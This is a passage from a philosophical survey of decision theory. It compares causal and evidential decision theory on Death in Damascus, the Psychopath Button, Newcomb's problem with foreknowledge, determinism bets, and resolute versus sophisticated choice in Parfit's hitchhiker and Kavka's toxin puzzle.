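The traveller stops updating when another round would change nothing. Under one rule that Joyce gives as an example, she multiplies her credence in each act by that act's value and divides by the value of the status quo, provided all these values are positive. Suppose she starts out 90% confident that she will go to Aleppo. Staying is then worth 900, going is worth 99, and the status quo is worth 0.1 × 900 + 0.9 × 99 = 179.1. Her credence in going falls to 0.9 × 99 / 179.1, or about 0.4975. Staying is now worth 497.5 and going 501.5, so the next round raises her credence in going to about 0.4995. Other rules take more rounds to get there.

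Arntzenius, who used Desire Reflection against EDT, builds his own theory on this model because he thinks CDT also leads to foreseeable regret in such cases. His deliberational decision theory requires a rational person's credences about her own acts to be in equilibrium, meaning that her rules give her no reason to change them. He regards the step-by-step process as a teaching aid, since an ideally rational person would be in equilibrium all along.

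Arntzenius calls the traveller's state at 0.4995 a mixed decision, by which he means a set of credences about what she will do. She doesn't toss a weighted coin. People rarely have a suitable device, and anyone who had one would face a different choice, with every setting of the device as a further option. Because his theory assesses credences, it doesn't determine which act is rational, which he admits is odd. One attraction of the theory is its link to game theory. If players start with the same credences, treat one another's acts as uncorrelated and know one another's updating rules, their deliberational equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing her strategy alone.

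The equilibrium removes the traveller's regret only while she remains undecided. When she sets off for Aleppo, she becomes certain that she is going, and she will wish she had stayed.

### The psychopath button

Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, from 2007, has the same instability, but one of the two mistakes is much worse than the other. In Arntzenius's numerical version, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like them dead, but he does not want to die himself. Pressing is worth 10 if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He is only 1% confident that he is a psychopath, but he thinks pressing would be strong evidence that he is. His credence that he is a psychopath is 90% conditional on pressing and zero conditional on not pressing.

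Before Johnny decides, CDT values pressing the button at 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, which is more than the 0 for not pressing. Many people think he would be foolish to press, because anyone who decides to press has good reason to expect to die. Arntzenius has no strong intuition that pressing is wrong, and he can imagine a causal theorist treating the case like Newcomb's problem. But it troubles him that Johnny will regret either decision. If Johnny decides to press, the value of pressing falls to −89, and if he decides not to, he becomes sure that he is not a psychopath and the value rises to 10.

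Joyce answers Egan with another of Egan's cases, the Murder Lesion. A woman is aiming a gun at a king whose death would improve things. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. 30% of her population have a brain lesion that would make them miss. Of those with the lesion, 70% have the nerve to shoot, compared with 10% of the others. She initially values shooting at 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 10 = 4. But people who shoot have a 75% chance of having the lesion, so once she has decided to shoot, the value falls to −5.

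Egan reads CDT as requiring her to shoot because shooting has the higher value at the start. Joyce replies that her credences at any moment determine how she should evaluate her acts at that moment, but that she may act on the evaluation only if she meets two further conditions. Her credences must reflect all her evidence about what her acts would cause, including evidence about her own inclinations. She must also be able to believe confidently that she will do the act she values more. Her initial preference for shooting meets neither condition, because it depends on her being only 28% confident that she will shoot. When she notices the preference, she should become more confident that she will shoot, and therefore that she has the lesion. She can act only when her credence in the lesion reaches 50%. Both acts are then worth 0, and she may pick either.

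At that point, her confidence that she will shoot depends on how she updates. It is 60% if she holds fixed how strongly each act indicates the lesion, and 40% if she holds fixed how the lesion affects people's behaviour. Joyce leans towards the second method, on which the agent sees her choice as partly an effect of the lesion, but has no principled argument against the first. Shooting and holding fire tie in both cases.

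On this account a rational agent may still foresee regret. If the woman decides to shoot and becomes sure that she will, she gains new evidence that she has the lesion and will wish she had held fire, but if she decides to hold fire, she will wish she had shot. A rule against choices one knows one will regret would forbid both, so Egan cannot use it to defend holding fire. Randomising need not help. If a device's result is unrelated to the lesion, deciding to use it gives her no evidence about her hands, so by her starting credences she would do better to shoot outright.

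Joyce's reply defeats the charge that CDT requires Johnny to press the button, but it does not give the verdict many people wanted, that he must leave it alone. With Arntzenius's figures, the acts tie when Johnny is 1/11 confident that he is a psychopath and 10/99 confident that he will press. On Joyce's view, he may then press. Someone who finds pressing foolish will object that if Johnny presses, he will be 90% sure that he is about to die. Joyce's defender can answer that Johnny does not have that evidence until he picks.

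### Using the news before deciding

Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, objects that this evidence is entirely predictable. The traveller already knows what she would learn by deciding to go to Aleppo, so she can take it into account before she decides. Gallow agrees with causal theorists that she should ignore news about how good the world already is. But an act can also bring news about how much better or worse it makes things than the alternative would, and he thinks this news should count. For a choice between A and B, he measures it by

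I<sub>A</sub>(A, B) = Σ P(K | A) × [U(A & K) − U(B & K)]

This is the amount by which she would expect A to do better than B if she learned that she had chosen A. She should prefer A if this number is higher than the corresponding one for B. In Newcomb's problem it is $1,000 for taking both boxes and −$1,000 for taking one, so Gallow's chooser takes both. The other two cases come out as follows:

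- In Damascus, staying scores −999 and going scores −1,001, so the traveller should stay.
- At the button, refraining scores −10 and pressing scores −89, so Johnny should refrain.

In those two cases, learning that you have chosen an act is always bad news about that act, and Gallow recommends the act for which the news is less bad. Gallow therefore reaches Egan's verdict about the button while still recommending taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

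With three or more options, comparing acts in pairs can produce circular preferences. In one of Gallow's examples, P beats Q by 115, Q beats R by 80 and R beats P by 15. David Barnett, who agrees with Gallow about choices between two acts, accepts such circular preferences, but Gallow considers them irrational. Gallow accepts the strongest preferences first and discards any that would complete a circle, a method he adapts from a voting rule by Nicolaus Tideman. In the example, he discards the preference for R over P, which leaves P as the best choice. If two preferences are equally strong, the result can depend on which one the agent considers first.

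Gallow's theory has a further drawback for causal theorists. It sometimes ranks an unratifiable act above a ratifiable one, and in rare cases it favours a causally dominated act, just as Spencer and Wells favour the left-handed button press. Gallow sees this as a merit because he thinks such acts sometimes look like the rational choice.

Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, use the name Decision Dependence for the idea that what a person ought to do can depend on what she believes she will do. Under CDT as people ordinarily apply it, a traveller who is 30% confident of going to Aleppo ought to go, and one who is 70% confident ought to stay. Both decisions are self-frustrating, because reaching either makes it look worse. Hare and Hedden argue against theories that imply Decision Dependence. EDT and Gallow's theory don't imply it, because both use only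 credences conditional on the acts. The traveller should stay under both theories, but the woman at Newcomb's boxes should take both boxes only under Gallow's.

### Whether deliberation brings the two rules together

A follower of EDT can also deliberate in steps, and some philosophers have hoped that she would end up agreeing with CDT. Ellery Eells argued that whatever underlies both her choice and the prediction must work through her beliefs and desires, so once she knows what these are, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box. This is called the "metatickle" defence of EDT because knowing her own attitudes would tell her as much as a telltale tickle in her finger.

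How complete her self-knowledge has to be follows from EDT's formula. At the usual stakes,

V(one) − V(both) = $1,000,000 × [P(full | one) − P(full | both)] − $1,000

She prefers one box as long as the gap between the two conditional credences is more than 0.001. With a 99% predictor, the gap starts at 0.98.

Skyrms assumed that the gap closes as a woman becomes certain of either act, and found that Eells's defence can then fail. If she starts undecided, she leans towards one box, and the gap shrinks as she grows more certain of taking it. When the gap reaches 0.001, the two acts tie and she stops, almost certain that she will take one box. She ends up certain of taking both only if she started out nearly certain that she would.

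Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, questions whether she should stop there, since she may have more to learn about her own attitudes as long as her acts still carry evidence about the box. He therefore lets the two conditional credences approach each other throughout deliberation, even while the acts are tied. The gap between them then falls below 0.001, so taking both boxes becomes the better option under EDT and her leaning shifts towards it. She ends up certain of taking both, however she began.

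This argument requires an agent who acts "with integrity", which for Huttegger means she believes that only her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she endorses determine her choice. If she thinks the predictor knows something about how she decides that she cannot discover, part of the gap may remain. David Lewis had objected that decision theory should also advise people who lack full self-knowledge. Huttegger replies that the comparison should be between the best versions of the two rules. But at these stakes even his agent needs almost complete self-knowledge, because EDT still favours one box if she thinks that, given everything she knows about herself, the predictor could predict her choice with better than 50.05% accuracy.

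Khan applies the same model to Death in Damascus and finds that it no longer makes the two rules agree. For a follower of EDT, staying is worth 1,000 × P(Aleppo | stay) and going is worth 999 − 1,000 × P(Aleppo | go), where "Aleppo" means that Death is waiting there. She prefers to stay if the two conditional credences add up to more than 0.999, and to go if they add up to less. Deliberation need not change this sum, whereas in Newcomb's problem her preference depends on the difference between two conditional credences, which deliberation removes.

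Khan thinks the two credences most plausibly move towards each other at the same rate and meet at their average. Their sum then stays constant, so the traveller's initial credences determine which act she settles on. If Death is 99% reliable about both cities, her credences are 0.01 and 0.99, which add up to 1, and she becomes certain that she will stay. If he is only 98% reliable about people who go to Aleppo, the credences add up to 0.99, and she becomes certain that she will go. In both cases she differs from the deliberating causal theorist, who remains divided between the two acts.

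If her credences add up to exactly 0.999, every starting leaning is an equilibrium, so deliberation doesn't change it. If she starts from any other sum, she can reach the causal theorist's answer only if her two conditional credences change at different rates and she has exactly the right leaning when she reaches the tie. Khan finds a reconciliation that depends on these conditions contrived.

### When there is no equilibrium, or more than one

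Arntzenius shows that an equilibrium always exists if the agent considers finitely many acts and possible situations and her updating is continuous, meaning that small changes in her starting credences change the result only slightly. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that such updating leaves at least one set of credences unchanged. An agent who jumps to certainty in whichever act currently looks best does not update continuously, and in Damascus she would switch forever between staying and going. Even when an equilibrium exists, some ways of deliberating may not reach it.

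In Gallow's Cake in Damascus, either decision is self-reinforcing. A fairy godmother has left a cake, worth 10, in the city where she predicted the traveller would go. The chance that the cake is in Damascus is 90% given that the traveller goes there, and the chance that it is in Aleppo is 60% given that she goes there. CDT rates the two choices equally when she is 80% confident of going to Aleppo. If she starts above 80%, CDT favours Aleppo and deliberation makes her certain of going there, while if she starts below 80%, she ends up certain of going to Damascus.

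A causal theorist may say that this is right, because the traveller's initial leaning is a clue to what the godmother foresaw. Gallow grants that it sometimes is, but people do not always know their own leanings or choose in line with them. He adds that a traveller who starts out 90% confident that she will go to Aleppo is free to form the intention to go to Damascus. CDT counts the trip to Damascus as irrational at the outset, but as rational once she has formed that intention.

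To choose between equilibria, Arntzenius adds the rule that an ideally rational person is in an equilibrium at least as valuable as any other. Being certain of going to Damascus is worth 9 to the traveller and being certain of going to Aleppo is worth 6, so she should go to Damascus. But this rule can give weight to the kind of news that causal theorists want to exclude. Suppose that whenever the godmother predicts Aleppo, she also leaves gold worth 10 in both cities. Aleppo is now worth 6 + 0.6 × 10 = 12 and Damascus is worth 9 + 0.1 × 10 = 10, so by Arntzenius's rule the traveller should go to Aleppo, because of gold that she would find in either city. The gold doesn't affect Gallow's measure, which still favours Damascus by 8 to 2.

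## Backward causation and messages from the future

So far, every predictor has worked from evidence that existed before the choice. If a predictor received news of the choice itself from the future, CDT would agree with EDT about what the woman at the boxes should do. A chooser who received such news would know how things will turn out while she is still deciding.

These arrangements differ in what makes an early event match a later one:

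| Arrangement | Example | Why the events match |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from earlier evidence | On Monday a predictor studies her character and foresees Tuesday's choice | Her character leads to both the forecast and the choice |
| Foreknowledge | On Monday an oracle reports that she will survive Tuesday's battle | Her survival causes the report |
| Act that causes an earlier event | On Monday a predictor fills the box after reading a letter that someone posts on Tuesday | Her choice causes the letter, which causes him to fill the box |

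In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow counts knowledge of the future as foreknowledge only if the future events themselves cause it. Knowing that it will snow in Toronto next winter does not qualify. Foreknowledge therefore always involves some backward causation, but it need not give the agent control over anything in the past that she cares about. If she buys armour and survives because of it, her purchase helps cause the oracle's earlier report, but she does not care about the report itself. The letter in the last example, by contrast, matters because it determines whether there is money in the box.

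### When the choice causes the forecast

If the predictor reads such a letter, the expected value under CDT is $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, point out that followers of CDT and EDT would still have different reasons for taking one box. A follower of CDT takes one box because she believes her choice causes it to be filled, while a follower of EDT would take one box even if she knew nothing about the letter.

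A follower of CDT who is unsure how the predictor works has to weigh both possibilities. Let q be her credence that her choice perfectly controls the contents through backward causation, and 1 − q her credence that it has no influence on them. Let p be her credence that the box is full if she has no influence. The causal values are:

- one box: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × (p × $1,000,000 + $1,000)

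Subtracting the second from the first leaves q × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so she should take one box if q exceeds 0.001, whatever the value of p. This threshold is the small prize divided by the large one, so it rises to 0.1 in Mary's version of the problem, where $1 and $10 are at stake. If backward causation would produce the right contents only 99% of the time, the threshold at the standard stakes rises to about 0.00102.

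This threshold applies to q, her credence that the predictor has news from the future, not to his accuracy. If she is certain that he uses only old brain scans, then q = 0, and under CDT she should take both boxes even if he has never been wrong. But a long run of perfect forecasts might be some evidence that he does have news from the future, and a causal theorist who admits this could find it hard to keep q below one in a thousand. Neal's condition that the predictor cannot see into the future is therefore essential for the two rules to give different answers.

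### Armour before a battle

In Ahmed's armour case, a woman can spend her savings on armour that would greatly improve her chance of surviving tomorrow's battle. Before she decides, a time traveller tells her whether she will survive. Armour seems a waste of money if she hears that she will die, and unnecessary if she hears that she will live. Ahmed concludes that she should not buy it after either report, although she should obviously buy it if she hears nothing. If he is right, it is sometimes a mistake to do what a better-informed friend would certainly advise, which undermines the argument that one should take both of Newcomb's boxes because such a friend would advise it.

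Schwarz denies that the reports make armour pointless. Suppose the woman hears that she will die and decides against armour. She should then expect to die without it, quite probably from a blow it would have stopped, so she should think her decision is a mistake. If she decides to buy armour instead, she should expect to die wearing it. She would probably have died without it too, but might have survived, and either way she would have kept her money. Each decision makes the other look better, as in Death in Damascus.

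In Gallow's version of the case, the agent's chance of survival is 90% with armour and 10% without. Survival is worth 10 and keeping her savings is worth 1, so the four outcomes are worth 10 (survives in armour), 11 (survives without it), 0 (dies in armour) and 1 (dies without it). Gallow uses the original chances to calculate what the act she does not choose would have given her. Not buying is then worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2, and buying is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

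| What actually happens | Value of buying | Value of not buying |
|---|---|---|
| She survives in armour | 10 | 2 |
| She survives without armour | 9 | 11 |
| She dies in armour | 0 | 2 |
| She dies without armour | 9 | 1 |

Let c be her credence that she will buy the armour. If she hears that she will survive, only the first two rows remain possible, and the causal values are:

- buy: 10c + 9(1 − c) = 9 + c
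- don't buy: 2c + 11(1 − c) = 11 − 9c

Buying is better if c is above 0.2 and worse if c is below 0.2. She can therefore settle on either act, or remain undecided at exactly 0.2. Schwarz finds these three equilibria after good news. He would choose the most valuable one, in which she goes without armour and expects 11 instead of 10. He adds that if she also cares about being injured, she should definitely buy.

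After bad news, the last two rows give 9 − 9c for buying and 1 + c for not buying. Buying is now better only if c is *below* 0.8, so neither decision is stable.

The report is also evidence about what she will do. If she was evenly undecided beforehand, good news makes her 90% confident that she will wear armour, because people in armour usually survive. Bad news lowers her confidence to 10%. At those credences, buying is worth 7 more than not buying after either report, the same difference as before she heard it. Schwarz thinks that after good news, step-by-step deliberation would probably lead her to buy.

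Schwarz expects intuitions about the armour to divide as they do over Newcomb's problem. If they do, Ahmed's example gives causal theorists no new reason to change their minds.

### Whether to obey the report, believe it or avoid it

Arntzenius's proof that CDT respects the evaluations of later selves does not cover the time traveller's report, because news of what happens after an act can change how likely each of its outcomes seems. Before hearing the report, the woman is 90% confident that she will survive if she buys armour. Afterwards, she is certain either that she will survive or that she won't.

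If she puts these certainties into Lewis's formula, buying is worth 10 and not buying 11 after good news, and buying is worth 0 and not buying 1 after bad news. Buying was worth 7 more than not buying before the report, but it is worth 1 less afterwards, whether the news is good or bad. Arntzenius criticized EDT for this kind of foreseeable reversal. Gallow notes that Lewis himself thought decisions with foreknowledge "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems".

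Arntzenius also considers a version of CDT, due to Joyce, that avoids the reversal. It assigns each act a value in each complete possible world, based on what the act would cause there, and weights these values by the agent's credences in the worlds. News changes only the weights, so if the agent satisfies van Fraassen's principle about belief, her expected later evaluation must equal her present one, even when the news comes from the future. The table for the armour case works this way. For a woman who starts evenly undecided, buying is worth 9.9 after good news and 8.1 after bad, which averages to the original 9.

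If she takes the time traveller's report to settle whether she survives, whatever she does, she never buys armour. EDT has this result because, whichever report she hears, she does better to keep her savings. But someone who will go without armour after either report has only a 10% chance of surviving. Before the time traveller arrives, she can work out that her prospects are worth 2 if she listens and 9 if she covers her ears and buys armour. A follower of EDT would therefore give up a great deal to avoid free and truthful information.

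Alternatively, she can believe the report without treating it as a reason to skip the armour. Gallow distinguishes knowing that she will survive from knowing that she will survive *whatever she does*. If she buys the armour and survives, the armour may be the reason.

An agent should not always take a report about her future choice for granted. If an oracle tells her that she will choose $1 over $100, she should still take the $100. As she carries out her intention to do so, she should become more confident that the oracle was wrong or that she misremembers what it said. Gallow compares her to someone who knows that he will sleep through an important meeting. His knowledge depends on his own irrational choice to stay in bed, so it can't justify that choice.

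### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Arntzenius also describes a case in which true reports about the future seem to cost followers of EDT money. Mary must repeatedly choose between two bets that Harry offers on baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. The Yankees win 90% of the games. Before each choice, a perfect oracle tells Mary whether she will win her bet, but not which team will win.

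If Mary hears that she will win, the Yankees bet is worth $1 under EDT and the Red Sox bet is worth $2. If she hears that she will lose, they are worth −$2 and −$1. Under EDT she therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents per game (0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1). Ignoring the oracle and betting on the Yankees would earn her an average of 70 cents per game. According to Arntzenius, a follower of CDT does this, because she weights her winnings by her credence that the Yankees will win.

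A defender of EDT may object that the oracle's report makes Mary's deliberation oscillate. Suppose she hears that she will lose and leans towards betting on the Red Sox, because she would lose less on that bet. If she bets on the Red Sox and loses, the Yankees must win, so she should bet on the Yankees. But she is going to lose, so if she bets on the Yankees, the Yankees must lose, and she should bet on the Red Sox.

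This objection weakens the verdict for CDT more than the verdict for EDT. Mary changes her mind only when she infers which team will win and then compares the bets with that result held fixed, which is causal reasoning. Under EDT, she compares −$2 with −$1 whichever bet she is leaning towards, so she does not oscillate if she follows it strictly.

Under CDT, let y be Mary's credence that the Yankees will win. The Yankees bet is worth 3y − 2 and the Red Sox bet is worth 2 − 3y, so she should bet on the Yankees if y exceeds two thirds. If she was evenly undecided before the oracle spoke, y is still 0.9 after either report, and Arntzenius's verdict follows. It may not last as she makes up her mind:

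- If she has heard that she will lose, becoming confident that she will bet on the Yankees makes her expect them to lose. The two bets tie when she is one third confident of choosing the Yankees, and neither decision is stable.
- If she has heard that she will win, either decision is stable. Being certain of the Yankees bet is worth $1, and being certain of the Red Sox bet is worth $2. Arntzenius's own rule of preferring the most valuable equilibrium would then favour the Red Sox, just as EDT does.

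The case still counts against EDT because someone who follows it can foresee that listening to the oracle will cost her money. But CDT recommends the Yankees every time only if Mary does not fully combine the report with what she learns about her own choice.

### Where to put the foreknowledge

Gallow argues that foreknowledge raises no *new* problems for CDT, provided the theory has the right account of what would happen if the agent acted differently. To see why this account matters, suppose a bet costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, but an oracle has announced that the coin will land tails. If CDT uses the coin's chances, the bet is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, so it recommends a bet that the agent knows she will lose.

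Jack Spencer, whose work with Wells defends taking both boxes, responds that if the agent really has foreknowledge, the chance of heads cannot be 50%. Gallow keeps the chance at 50% but denies that it is the right one to use. If someone declines a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, people naturally say he would have won. They hold the result fixed because betting would not have influenced the coin. If CDT holds fixed everything causally independent of the choice, the bet is worth −$50 and she should refuse it.

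The armour is different because buying it does influence whether she survives. Here, the advice from Gallow's version of CDT depends on what the agent expects to do. He considers this a fault, but it is the same one CDT has in Damascus. Holding independent facts fixed therefore solves the problem of the bet but not that of the armour, which still needs a theory that can handle unstable choices.

Christopher Hitchcock and Reuben Stern propose new rules instead. Gallow presents the differences as a matter of the order in which the agent takes account of her evidence and supposes that she performs an act:

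- In CDT, she first updates on all her evidence, including the foreknowledge, and then supposes that she performs the act.
- In Hitchcock's rule, she first supposes that she performs the act, using credences that reflect no evidence, and then updates on everything she knows.
- In Stern's rule, she updates on her ordinary evidence, and then supposes both that she performs the act and that the foretold event happens.

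All three give the same results when she has no foreknowledge. Gallow separates CDT from Hitchcock's rule with a case he credits to John Roberts. Santa has left two presents, one for a girl and one for her sister. One contains a toy and the other contains coal. The girl can put a sticker on either present, and an oracle tells her that the one she chooses will contain the toy. Suppose the toy is worth 1 to her and she thinks she and her sister are equally likely to get it. Under CDT, both placements are worth one half, because the sticker cannot move the toy. Under Hitchcock's rule, putting the sticker on her own present is worth 1 and putting it on her sister's is worth 0.

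Gallow asks what an onlooker who has seen inside the presents would think if the chooser paid $90 to put the sticker on her own. Whether the toy is hers or her sister's, the $90 buys her nothing. This argument parallels the one about a friend who has looked inside Newcomb's opaque box, and a follower of EDT will no doubt answer it the same way.

In Stern's example, a smoker learns from a future medical test that her lungs will blacken. Smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, so Stern thinks she may as well enjoy her cigarettes. Gallow adds the assumption that the smoker is confident nothing except smoking would blacken her lungs. In that case, she does not know that they will blacken regardless of what she does, and if she smokes and dies, smoking will have killed her. If she refrains, she gains evidence that the test was wrong.

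Stern's rule also has trouble with a choice between $1 and $100. Suppose the oracle says that the agent will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If she holds this fixed while supposing that she takes the $1, she still imagines ending up $100 richer. The two options then have equal value under the rule, which permits her to take $1 instead of $100. This seems worse than any result Gallow's version of CDT gives in these cases.

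### Changing the account of causation

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, thinks that foreknowledge shows something about causation. His argument begins with Lewis's Principal Principle, the rule that credences should match known chances. Lewis made an exception for evidence such as a glimpse of the result in a crystal ball. Someone who trusts the ball should believe what it shows, whatever the chances are.

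Price argues that this exception conflicts with Lewis's support for CDT. A crystal ball might reveal what will happen given each act the agent could perform. If she bases her credences on that evidence and her choice on those credences, she is following EDT. Price regards Newcomb's problem as a case of this sort, because she can infer from the predictor's record what to expect given each choice.

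To remove the conflict, Price borrows an idea from Ned Hall, who proposed that crystal balls show that the chances are unusual rather than overriding them. Similarly, Price says that Newcomb's problem is a case in which causation is unusual, not one in which causal and evidential dependence separate. On his view, a belief counts as causal partly because it constrains the conditional credences EDT uses. CDT and EDT then agree, and both recommend taking one box in the most supernatural versions of the problem. In more realistic versions, Price sides with those who take both boxes.

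Price anticipates the complaint that this merely changes the meaning of "cause". Gallow's sticker example gives the complaint some force. Gallow says Price must hold that putting the sticker on a present today causes Santa to have put the toy in it yesterday, which an onlooker who has already seen the toy will find hard to accept. Price's view also changes what the threshold for q means. A causal theorist normally asks first whether her choice influences the box and then decides what to do. If causation is partly defined by its role in rational choice, she cannot settle q before settling which evidence should guide her.

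Nikk Effingham, whose argument Bourne and Caddick Bourne examine, keeps CDT but holds that time travel creates additional causal connections. In one case, taken from Daniel Nolan, a time traveller joins an archaeological dig where people keep whatever they find. A newspaper from the future reports that a person with one thumb will find a valuable statue. Everyone at the dig has both thumbs, but the traveller has hedge clippers and would rather have the statue than keep both of hers. Effingham thinks it is rational for her to cut off a thumb.

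If she does so and finds the statue, her injury will have helped to cause the newspaper's report. Bourne and Caddick Bourne note that this does not mean the injury helps her find the statue, which is what CDT would need. Effingham argues for this stronger connection using a bet on whether a time traveller will kill his own grandfather in 1930, when the death would prevent the traveller's birth. Nobody should bet on the killing at any odds, because it is impossible. Something must prevent it, even if only a bizarre accident could. Effingham infers that when time travel is involved, an agent should expect an improbable event to follow her act rather than an impossible one. He then treats that event as causally dependent on her act, although nothing physical connects them.

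Bourne and Caddick Bourne argue that a causal theorist can coherently resist Price and Effingham and still take both boxes. They compare her to a man who ignores a superstitious friend's warning, walks under a ladder, and immediately trips, loses his keys down a drain and sees his hat crushed by a car. He looks ridiculous, but he has not reasoned badly. Someone who takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000 looks ridiculous in the same way, and so does someone who takes one box and leaves $1,000 on the table. Messages from the future make such choices look more absurd, and Bourne and Caddick Bourne think people mistake this absurdity for irrationality. Their view does not help the chooser decide, nor is it meant to.

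### When earlier facts determine the act

The past and the laws of nature might together settle a person's choice as firmly as any true report from the future. Ahmed uses this possibility in a bet on a proposition P, which says that yesterday's state of the world and the laws of nature rule out her raising her arm now. She places the bet by raising her arm or not:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
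| Raise her arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Don't raise it | $1 | −$10 |

Raising her arm pays $9 more in either column, and she cannot influence the past or the laws, so standard CDT recommends it. But if she is certain the world is deterministic, she knows that P is false if she raises her arm and true if she doesn't, so she is certain to lose $1 by raising it and to win $1 by keeping it down. Ahmed concludes that she should keep it down.

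In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment agrees with Ahmed about this bet but wants to keep what is right in CDT. He recommends deferring to a hypothetical self who knows all the "unaffected" facts, those the decision does not causally influence. Without backward causation, these include the whole past and the laws of nature. But if the choice causes an earlier event, as when a letter from tomorrow reaches the predictor, that event is not an unaffected fact.

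The unaffected facts may themselves rule out one of the acts. Kment therefore has the agent assess each act on the assumption that these facts leave it possible. His rule combines EDT and CDT:

value of A = d × V(A if determined) + (1 − d) × U(A if not determined)

V is the value under EDT and U is the value under CDT. The weight d is her credence that the unaffected facts determine whether she does A, given that they leave A possible. The rule matches EDT if she is certain that they determine her act, so she keeps her arm down in Ahmed's bet, and it matches CDT if she is certain that they do not.

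Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 99% reliable and the chooser's credence that the box is full is 0.5. Taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000 if she is certain that earlier facts determine her choice, but the values are $500,000 and $501,000 if she is certain that they don't. Assuming that d is the same for both acts, she should take one box if d exceeds about 0.00102. For someone evenly undecided between the acts, this threshold corresponds to a credence of about one in 490 that earlier facts determine her choice. Few people could rule out determinism that confidently, so at these stakes most people who followed Kment's rule would take one box.

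Critics might object that the rule makes too much of a small difference. Suppose the chooser is certain that earlier facts give one of her two acts a 99.99% chance, but doesn't know which act. Under Kment's rule, she should take both boxes. If she becomes certain that the chance is 100%, taking one box suddenly becomes better than taking both by $979,000, although the predictor is no more reliable than before. Kment replies that the chooser's evidence about the opaque box changes just as suddenly. With a chance of 99.99%, both acts are possible, so she learns nothing about the box by supposing that one of them is possible. With a chance of 100%, only the act she will perform is possible, so supposing that she *can* take one box is as informative as supposing that she *will*.

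## Keeping to an earlier self's plan or commitment

The day before the forecast, the woman in Newcomb's problem wanted to be someone who would take one box. If she follows causal decision theory (CDT), today she wants to take both. The question of whether she should defer to her earlier self arises only if that self left her free to choose.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, consider an agent who can pay $300,000 before the forecast for a contract that fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. The fine exceeds the $1,000 she would gain by taking both, so if she signs, she will take only one, and the predictor will fill the opaque box. A follower of CDT who thinks both forecasts equally likely values signing at $700,000 and refusing at $501,000, so she signs. A follower of EDT refuses, because she will take one box anyway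 and expects $990,000 without the contract.

The contract is a form of external binding, which changes the later options or their payoffs. If the woman had merely decided yesterday to take one box, her options today would be unchanged. Such a decision can guide her only if she has some reason to act on it, and philosophers disagree about whether she does.

### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice

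Writers on choice over time distinguish three ways of handling a plan:

- A myopic chooser starts on whichever plan looks best now, without asking whether she will later want to finish it.
- A sophisticated chooser works out what she will do at the last choice, takes that as fixed, and reasons backwards to the best first step.
- A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because she adopted it, even where another act would look better to someone deciding afresh.

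Parfit's hitchhiker, a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit, separates them. A traveller is stranded in the desert with no money. A driver will take her to town if she will pay him once they arrive. He can't make her pay, but he can tell from her face whether she will. Suppose dying is worth 0 to her, rescue is worth 1,000 and paying costs 100. For another 50, she can sign a pledge that would make refusing to pay more expensive than paying.

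| What she does in the desert | What she would do in town | What the driver does | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises to pay | Pay | Takes her | 900 |
| Promises to pay | Keep the money | Leaves her | 0 |
| Signs the pledge | Pay | Takes her | 850 |

The myopic traveller makes the free promise because promising and then paying is the best plan she can see. She doesn't consider that in town she will prefer to keep her 100. The driver can tell she won't pay, so he leaves her to die. The sophisticated traveller knows she wouldn't keep the promise, so she signs the pledge and ends up with 850. If nobody offers her a pledge, she dies too. The resolute traveller promises, pays and ends up with 900.

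Under both EDT and CDT, the traveller should keep her money once she is in town. She already knows she is safe, so paying would neither cause her rescue nor be evidence of it. In the desert, though, both theories rank promising and paying as the best plan. Both therefore violate dynamic consistency, the requirement that the plan judged best beforehand is also the one it is rational to carry out.

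### The case for resolute choice

Edward McClennen, who defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), argued that sophisticated choosers do worse by their own standards. The sophisticated traveller spends 50 to keep her later self from abandoning the plan, which leaves her with 850, while a resolute traveller would have 900. Her self in the desert and her self in town both prefer 900 to 850, so resolute choice serves both of them better. An opponent will reply that the self in town can have 1,000 by abandoning the plan, and prefers that to 900.

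David Gauthier, another defender of resolute choice, proposed testing a plan by whether the agent can expect to do better by continuing it than she would have done if she had never adopted it. The traveller's plan passes, because paying leaves her with 900 and without the plan she would be dead. A threat to retaliate if attacked can fail the test. If the attack comes anyway, and retaliating would leave the agent worse off than if she had never made the threat, she should not retaliate. The test's weakness is that it compares continuing with never having made the plan, which the traveller cannot choose once she is in town. Of the two things she can choose, keeping the money is worth more.

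A promise to a rescuer may give the traveller a moral reason to pay, which complicates the example. Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle avoids this. A billionaire offers a woman $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check her intention, and if she has it, she will receive the money by morning and keep it whether or not she drinks. The rules forbid hypnosis and outside incentives such as side bets.

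She knows at midnight that by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink. Kavka concluded that she can't form the intention, because people cannot intend to do what they know they will have no reason to do. The sophisticated chooser therefore gets nothing. On Gauthier's test she should drink, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. If she accepts the test, she can form the intention and collect the money. Opponents of this view will say that this shows only that she would benefit from accepting the test.

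### Why an ordinary decision carries weight

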